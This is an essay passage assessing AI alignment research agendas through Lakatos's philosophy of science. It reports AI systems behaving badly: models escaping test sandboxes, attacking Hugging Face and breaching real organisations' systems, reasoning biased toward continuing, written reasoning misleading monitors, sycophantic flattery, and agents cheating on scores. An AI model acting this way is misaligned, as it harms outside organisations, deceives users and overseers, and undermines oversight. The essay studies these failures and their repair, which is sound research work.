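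Two years later Soares reported that the new directions had ["largely failed"], and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) attributed the decision to less concrete progress than expected. Work on agent foundations continued, and the two public results that MIRI found most interesting that year came from it. Because the failed work stayed private, outsiders cannot tell which results disappointed the researchers, or whether they tried to repair them before moving on.

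In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. According to MIRI (2024), alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI added that it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI research for a long time. A member of its communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko, wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

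The researchers stopped giving the plan priority because they expected advanced AI to arrive before they could finish it. None of these statements mentions a theorem that had turned out false or a listed problem that was a mistake. Lakatos dismissed technological urgency as a reason for choosing problems, but he was writing about physicists, who could leave a difficult problem to the next generation.

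### One round of builder and breaker

ARC's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, sets out the problem that Wentworth's imagined Alice gave up on, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows. Its example is a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose actions that seem to leave the diamond in place. But a thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally, while people would see only a diamond in the footage it predicts.

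The three researchers played two roles. A *builder* proposes a way to train the system, and a *breaker* describes how it could go wrong. The breaker's story must be coherent but need not be likely. The builder then revises the proposal or gives it up.

In one possible round, the builder proposes training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on scenes they understand. The breaker replies that this training can't distinguish between two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's own model of the scene, while a *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both would get every training question right, because people are right about those scenes, but they would disagree about the stolen diamond, which is the case that matters.

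The builder now adds a penalty for complexity, hoping that direct translation is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker answers that this depends on the predictor. In an invented example, imitating a person always takes a million parameters. Translating for a small predictor that uses human concepts might take a hundred thousand, so the penalty favours the honest reporter. For a much larger predictor with unfamiliar concepts, translation might take ten million. The same penalty would then favour the human simulator, so the builder has to try something else.

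No proposal in the report survived every counterexample. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. It gave 32 prizes for ideas it thought worth having, but none of the winning proposals solved the problem.

### Is a planned counterexample a reaction?

The revisions within a round of ARC's method are self-set, as Newton's was when he let the sun move. Almost every step answers a failure, but a problem is reactive only when a claim has failed, and the builder offers candidates for someone to break, not claims. ARC also described the procedure before most of the counterexamples existed. Counting every response to a failure as reactive would wrongly give ARC a reactive share near 100 per cent. The problem raised by the obfuscated arguments of 2020 is reactive, however, because those arguments counted against a published claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

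Any group could abuse this answer by calling its claims proposals, so that none of its papers would count as reactive. To prevent this, a coder should check what the group did with the proposal after the counterexample. If the group dropped or changed it, as the procedure requires, the counterexample was part of the plan. If the group kept recommending it, the proposal had become a claim, and later repairs to it are reactive.

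The hope that some proposal will survive must also be judged by the record so far. In 2021 the ARC researchers wrote that there wasn't yet much reason to believe they were stuck. The breaker could defeat a hundred proposals without refuting that claim, but the claim becomes less convincing as the years pass.

### From latent knowledge to rare outcomes

In 2022 ARC turned to a new kind of argument, the *heuristic argument*, which estimates a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu studied these arguments in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*.

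Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are fair coin tosses, *A* is true if *x* or *y* comes up heads, and *B* is true if *x* or *z* does. *A* and *B* are each true with probability 3/4. Someone who assumes they are independent estimates that both are true with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 0.56. A colleague points out that both depend on *x*. If *x* is heads, both are true, and if it is tails, both are true with probability 1/4. The estimate rises to 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, or about 0.63. A proof would never need correcting in this way, but people can often find a good estimate when they can't find a proof.

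ARC connected this kind of explanation to the vault. If researchers could explain why the predictor usually expects to see a diamond, they could check whether that explanation still holds for a new sequence of actions. Normally the diamond appears in the image because it is there. If it appears for another reason after a theft, the system could raise an alarm without anyone translating the predictor's concepts.

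By 2024 ARC had a narrower problem that it could test. A system might behave dangerously so rarely that ordinary testing never catches it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the probability that very small language models would produce a particular word, when that probability was between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. Their methods were limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. An output with a probability of one in ten million would appear an average of 0.0065 times in that many random runs, so simple sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

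One family of methods searched for inputs that produce the word, then corrected for having searched. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than simple sampling, but the search methods did best. This was mildly disappointing for ARC's approach, which is meant for cases where nobody can find a dangerous input by searching.

Neyman's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) states one of ARC's hopes as a conjecture that could be disproved. It concerns random reversible circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. Each of the 2^(2*n*) inputs ending in *n* zeros has about a 1 in 2^*n* chance of being a hit, meaning that its output also ends in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, there are about a million such inputs and a thousand expected hits, so a circuit with no hits would be an astonishing coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit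 with no hits has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program accepts only a few ordinary circuits, whatever explanation it is given. A disproof would mean that some striking behaviour has no short explanation, which would be a setback for ARC.

In late 2025 ARC made its target even more specific, which was to estimate a network's average output from the network's structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it released a set of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge. The largest one it thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

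### Plans that few results can refute

MIRI's public record contains few reactive papers, but this is weaker evidence about the agenda's health than it would be for sparse autoencoders. No observation can contradict a proved theorem. The claim that such theorems will help people build safe systems could fail, but Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody can explain why a practical smarter-than-human system solves the abstract problem until such systems exist. MIRI conceded in 2018 that the evidence of its growing understanding was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Researchers can follow an agenda like this for decades and find almost nothing that would force them to change the plan.

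MIRI replied that early understanding often looks like this. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few equations. The comparison leaves out that Faraday's notes recorded experiments, which other people could repeat whether or not they shared his intuitions.

Agent foundations was progressive up to 2017, in the sense available to mathematics, since it solved announced problems with tools that turned out to have other uses. From 2018 on, "stagnant" fits the public record better than "degenerating". The agenda produced little that was new, but its members didn't hide this with a string of repairs to failed claims, and they said openly when they were disappointed. The secrecy makes even that judgement uncertain. Work on the subject also continued after MIRI stopped prioritizing it. Levine describes recent work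 by Eisenstat and others on whether two minds that make the same predictions must share concepts, which is close to the 2014 problem of finding the things an agent's goals refer to.

ARC is harder to label. It has also stagnated on its original problem, with no training method surviving the breaker in nearly five years. David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, published three posts in 2025 on obstacles to its plans for finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating rare outcomes. One could describe the sequence of problems from latent knowledge to tiny networks as a retreat to easier questions. But in November 2025, Neyman thought ARC was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first joined as an intern in 2022, and he attributed this to its more specific goal.

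The order in which ARC took up these problems supports Neyman, at least for now. Each new problem makes failure easier to see, whereas a group trying to avoid refutation would have chosen problems that made it harder to see. But ARC has not yet shown that a method that beats sampling on a small network would help solve the original vault problem.

### A list for mathematicians

Levine's *Math for AI Safety*, dated 13 September 2026, is a more refutable list of eight open problems for mathematicians who are new to AI safety. Most include a simple first case. One problem is to prove or refute the idea that the geometrically simplest network for a certain kind of addition must also use a readable method. Another uses a one-dimensional version of the video game with the coin. The problem is to determine how likely the trained network is to follow "move right" instead of "go to the coin" if the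 coin's position varies in a small share of training episodes. By contrast, no single result could settle Soares and Fallenstein's earlier question of what sort of reasoning would reflect that an agent is "incomplete and potentially flawed".

The first problem on the list continues a line of work from MIRI. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. If a proof that both cooperate exists, each copy will find it and cooperate, and Löb's theorem turns this conditional fact into a proof that they do. The same theorem had kept agents from trusting their successors. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, and Levine asks how large that limit has to be.

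While checking this problem for Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in a proof Critch had published seven years earlier. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026, and other researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. So theoretical work can meet refutations if somebody looks for them. The problem still counts as self-set, since a draft of it existed before anyone noticed the gap.

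Levine's account of how he made the list also suggests that a dated plan can be too long to serve as evidence. Another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote about 200 pages of open problems for him in a single night, and the published eight came out of a long process of checking and selection. A plan of that length would be as little use to a coder as a vague one, because a group could later match almost any of its papers to a problem in it.

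## Is it a fault to work from failures when the aim is a safe system?

Lakatos was writing about theoretical science, where a physicist can leave a technologically urgent anomaly to the engineers. Alignment researchers have no one else to leave such problems to. Their field exists to prevent events like a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions or an agent breaking into a company's computers, so a researcher who set one aside to follow a plan would be neglecting the job. On this view, a high share of reactive work is not a sign of a bad agenda.

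The objection is right about the choice of problem, but researchers can still respond to an urgent failure well or badly. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators could not find the cause, so engineers modified the other Comets to guard against the causes they thought most likely, mainly fire, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later a second Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. That finding applied to every pressurised cabin, including those not yet built. Both responses were reactive, but only the second had content gain and made flying safer.

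Content gain matters at least as much in engineering as in physics. People use a system in situations nobody tested, and a repair that works only on the failure that prompted it won't protect them there.

### Defences that failed on re-examination

Research on image classifiers shows how badly reacting to failures can go. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. Researchers described the problem in 2013, and many others then published defences.

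Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year. All nine claimed to withstand an opponent with full access to the classifier, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven interfered with the standard tests without making the classifier much harder to fool. Six of those seven failed completely, with accuracy on altered images falling to between 0 and 9 per cent, and the other failed in part.

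Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated another thirteen published defences. By then most researchers accepted that they should test a defence against attackers who know how it works, and the designers of these thirteen had tried to do so. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate a variety of strategies, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. The 2018 figure comes closer to such an estimate, because it covers the defences of one kind at a single conference. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of defeated defences at over 50.

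Each defence came with a prediction that an attacker who kept the changes within a stated size would not do much better than the tests had. The prediction was new but failed, so these defences are ad hoc₂ in Lakatos's numbering. Their designers had judged them by existing tests, which a defence could pass without removing the cause of the problem.

The paper by Athalye and colleagues was itself a response to failures, and it taught people a good deal. It gave one explanation for seven separate cases and described warning signs that anyone could check. For example, every classifier should fail if the tester can change an image without limit, so if one seems to survive, the test is broken.

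One defence that held up was *adversarial training*, in the form that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues gave it. It starts from a stated principle, which is to choose the network's weights θ so that the average loss is as small as possible when each image *x* has undergone the worst change δ of at most size ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

Here *y* is the correct label and *L* measures the error. In practice the network trains on altered images until it learns to classify them correctly. In the re-examination, the network's accuracy on altered images fell to 47 per cent, but this didn't contradict what Mądry's team had claimed. Athalye and colleagues also noted that the method was hard to apply to large, varied collections of images and gave little protection against kinds of change that the network had not trained on. These limits gave researchers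 problems to work on next, much as a positive heuristic does.

*Certified robustness* goes further and proves that no change within the limit can alter the answer. A very simple classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results, and answer "cat" if the total is positive. If the sizes of the weights add up to 50 and nobody may change a pixel by more than 0.03, the total can move by at most 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. An image that scores 2 will therefore still be labelled "cat", but one that scores 1 has no guarantee. For a deep network, researchers have to work out such bounds through every layer, and loose bounds leave many images without a guarantee. Athalye and colleagues left two defences with proofs out of their test. A correct proof holds however clever the attacker is, but an attacker can still make a kind of change that the proof doesn't cover.

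The field has improved its methods since then, but slowly. Researchers set up public leaderboards that test every defence in the same way. One of these, RobustBench, holds 98 models from 2018 to 2024 in its largest category, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that the tests still lacked rigour and consistency. *Position* (2025), subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", argues that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that the corresponding problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The 2025 paper that counted over 50 defeated defences expects fewer outsiders to test defences for language models, because the tests need so much computing power. If so, a low number of published refutations would not show that the defences work.

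### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

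Some of OpenAI's responses repaired this one fault. It changed the model's standing instructions, restored the old version and added tests for sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy. More broadly, OpenAI decided to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good. That could catch failures that nobody has named yet, but it is a rule for staff rather than a claim about models.

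OpenAI's explanation does contain such a claim, that rewarding a model for users' approval can make it too agreeable. But the claim was not new, since Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the ratings. The episode mostly shows a company failing to use what researchers already knew.

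### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

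Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that both companies paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI included plans to improve security in its report on its incident. OpenAI also published an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates containment from the question of why the models acted as they did. To improve containment, the company isolated its test environments better and built a monitor that stops a run when a model tries to escape. It asked outside testers to check that every exercise has a solution and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since a model can discover that the second sentence is false. These measures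 repair the faults that caused the incidents, and they would be needed whatever the models had learned in training.

In September Anthropic changed its diagnosis. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often called the internet a simulation. Its researchers then edited the record of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, to make it clearer that the internet was real. When they ran the model again from that point, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the models had shown *recklessness* and *biased reasoning*, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It had described milder forms of both in earlier models.

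Three general claims came out of this work:

| Claim | Test | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that learns to cheat in training will also take harmful actions elsewhere | Train a model on 80 sets of tasks that allow cheating, then simulate the Hugging Face attack | It attacked in 38 per cent of runs, and eight released models never did | The simulation was simplified, and the company ran it itself |
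| Training a model to respect boundaries reduces biased reasoning | Retrain Mythos 5 from a halfway point with more tasks of this kind | Average bias of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.1 for the released model | It compares only two training runs, and a model gave the scores |
| A model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it | Hide the reasoning from the monitor | The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions instead of 1 per cent | In another incident the monitor depended on the written reasoning |

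The claim about cheating is the most impressive because it came before the incidents. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised a 2025 Anthropic paper in which a model that had learned to cheat also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. The 2026 experiment extended this to long cyberattacks. But cheating doesn't fully explain Anthropic's own incidents. Mythos 5 was among the models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, and the company found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning.

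The tasks behind the second claim also existed before anyone knew of the incidents. Some are impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model is rewarded only for accepting this. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the second, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The failure showed the value of work that researchers had already begun.

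### Ten failures and an automated researcher

A laboratory can also collect known failures and work through them systematically. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave this job to AI agents. It covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking, and measured each with three to five public benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already automated repairs for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

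For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried. Another model checked each method's code beforehand and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

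On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on the third, it scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

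The agents improved the scores for all ten failures and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained model in nearly all of the simulated conversations. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way. The defenders of image classifiers had run into a similar problem with their standard tests.

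Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found something better, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a reason to divide the work between people and agents, and warn that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers in the field.

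In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. This data closed 65 per cent of the gap, while Anthropic's full training of the released model closed 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the audit that produced the 65 per cent score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

The study has other limitations. Chen and colleagues tested for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear. They didn't check whether the repairs survive prolonged further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

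The repairs do well by the standard of content gain, since they worked on tests that had played no part in designing them, but they do much less to explain the failures. The agents used variants of one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, in 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy. The study does not establish why sycophancy and deception arise, or whether they share a cause. Lakatos would probably have called such repairs ad hoc₃, because they succeed without following from any common plan.

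### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of failures includes only those that somebody has noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Even then, the company's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

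Chen and colleagues name two more gaps. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, including some that are harmless in today's models but could be dangerous in stronger ones. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which limits how many repairs researchers can test. They say alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A list made from existing benchmarks therefore favours failures that are quick to measure, which is a form of the convenience Wentworth complained about.

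Tests cannot reveal some alignment problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project in which agents worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models more capable than people. Nobody can record such a model's answer as a failure without being able to judge it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, fear that this will mislead people who automate alignment research. Even if no agent sabotages the work, its results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect, leading developers to trust a system they had failed to align.

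Lists also present failures as separate items. According to Chen and colleagues, repairing one failure can make another worse, so in the Opus 4.8 test they required the agent to improve on all ten together. A list doesn't show which failures have a common cause, and unlike a plan, it doesn't set which to solve first.

### Is alignment immature or degenerating?

Lakatos thought trial and error was normal in a field that has no plan yet. Some alignment researchers now see it as a strength. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who finds alignment easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks models improve too gradually for one new model to gain decisive power. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step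 as the models change. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, adds that researchers can practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned.

This argument depends on failures that people can see and survive. Leike himself says the field is still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts there is enough time left for repeated attempts. The summer's incidents partly support both sides. Nobody has reported a catastrophe, and the companies learned from the incidents, but some of the failures stayed hidden for months.

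Alignment as a whole has never had a single plan to decline from, so only particular agendas within it can be called "degenerating". Most of the work in this section is better described as immature, but a field can stay immature indefinitely. Three kinds of evidence would help to show whether alignment is developing.

One question is whether researchers predict failures before they happen. Their record is mixed. They knew about sycophancy, biased reasoning and recklessness beforehand, but did not foresee the conditions in which these would do serious harm.

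Another test is whether work on one problem unexpectedly helps with others, since in a degenerating agenda each new failure would need its own repair. Biased reasoning fell in Anthropic's newest models before the company began tracking it closely, and the company credits training changes it had made for other reasons. If that explanation is right, some of its training methods reduce faults they weren't designed to address.

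The third is whether old faults return. Anthropic has been building tools against cheating in training since it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, which learned to cheat without anyone noticing until late in its training. In spring 2026 it still had to withdraw more than 10 per cent of its training environments until it had fixed cheating, broken tasks and similar problems. The repairs may be shallow, or the problem may grow with the models, since the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. Measuring the share of runs in which models cheat, in the same way for several generations, would help to decide between these explanations.

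As a more direct test, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from information about earlier ones. If such forecasts, published in advance, did better than repeating the list of past failures, researchers could start on some problems before those problems harmed anyone.
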